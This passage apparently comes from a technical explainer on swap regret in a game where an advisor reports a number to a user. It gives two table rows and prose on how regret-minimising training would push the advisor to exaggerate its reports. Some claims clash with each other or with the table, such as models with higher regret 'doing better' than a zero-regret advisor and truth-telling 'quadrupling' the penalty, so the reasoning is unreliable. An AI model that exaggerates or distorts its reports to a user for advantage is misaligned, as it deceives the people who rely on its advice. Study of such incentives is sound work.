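| The true number plus 0.12 | 0.0144 | 0 | 0.0144 |
| The true number plus 0.24 | 0 | 0.0144 | 0.0144 |

Regret holds the user's behaviour fixed, so it compares the rows within one column. Against the user who subtracts 0.12, the models have a swap regret of about 0.0144, because adding another 0.12 would remove the whole penalty. They still do better than an advisor in the equilibrium, whose regret is zero. A remap test against the same user would also show that telling the truth quadruples the penalty.

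These differences disappear in the last column, where the advisor loses nothing by being honest. But training that lowers regret against the current user would make the advisor exaggerate more. Once the user adjusted to this, the same remap would be profitable again.
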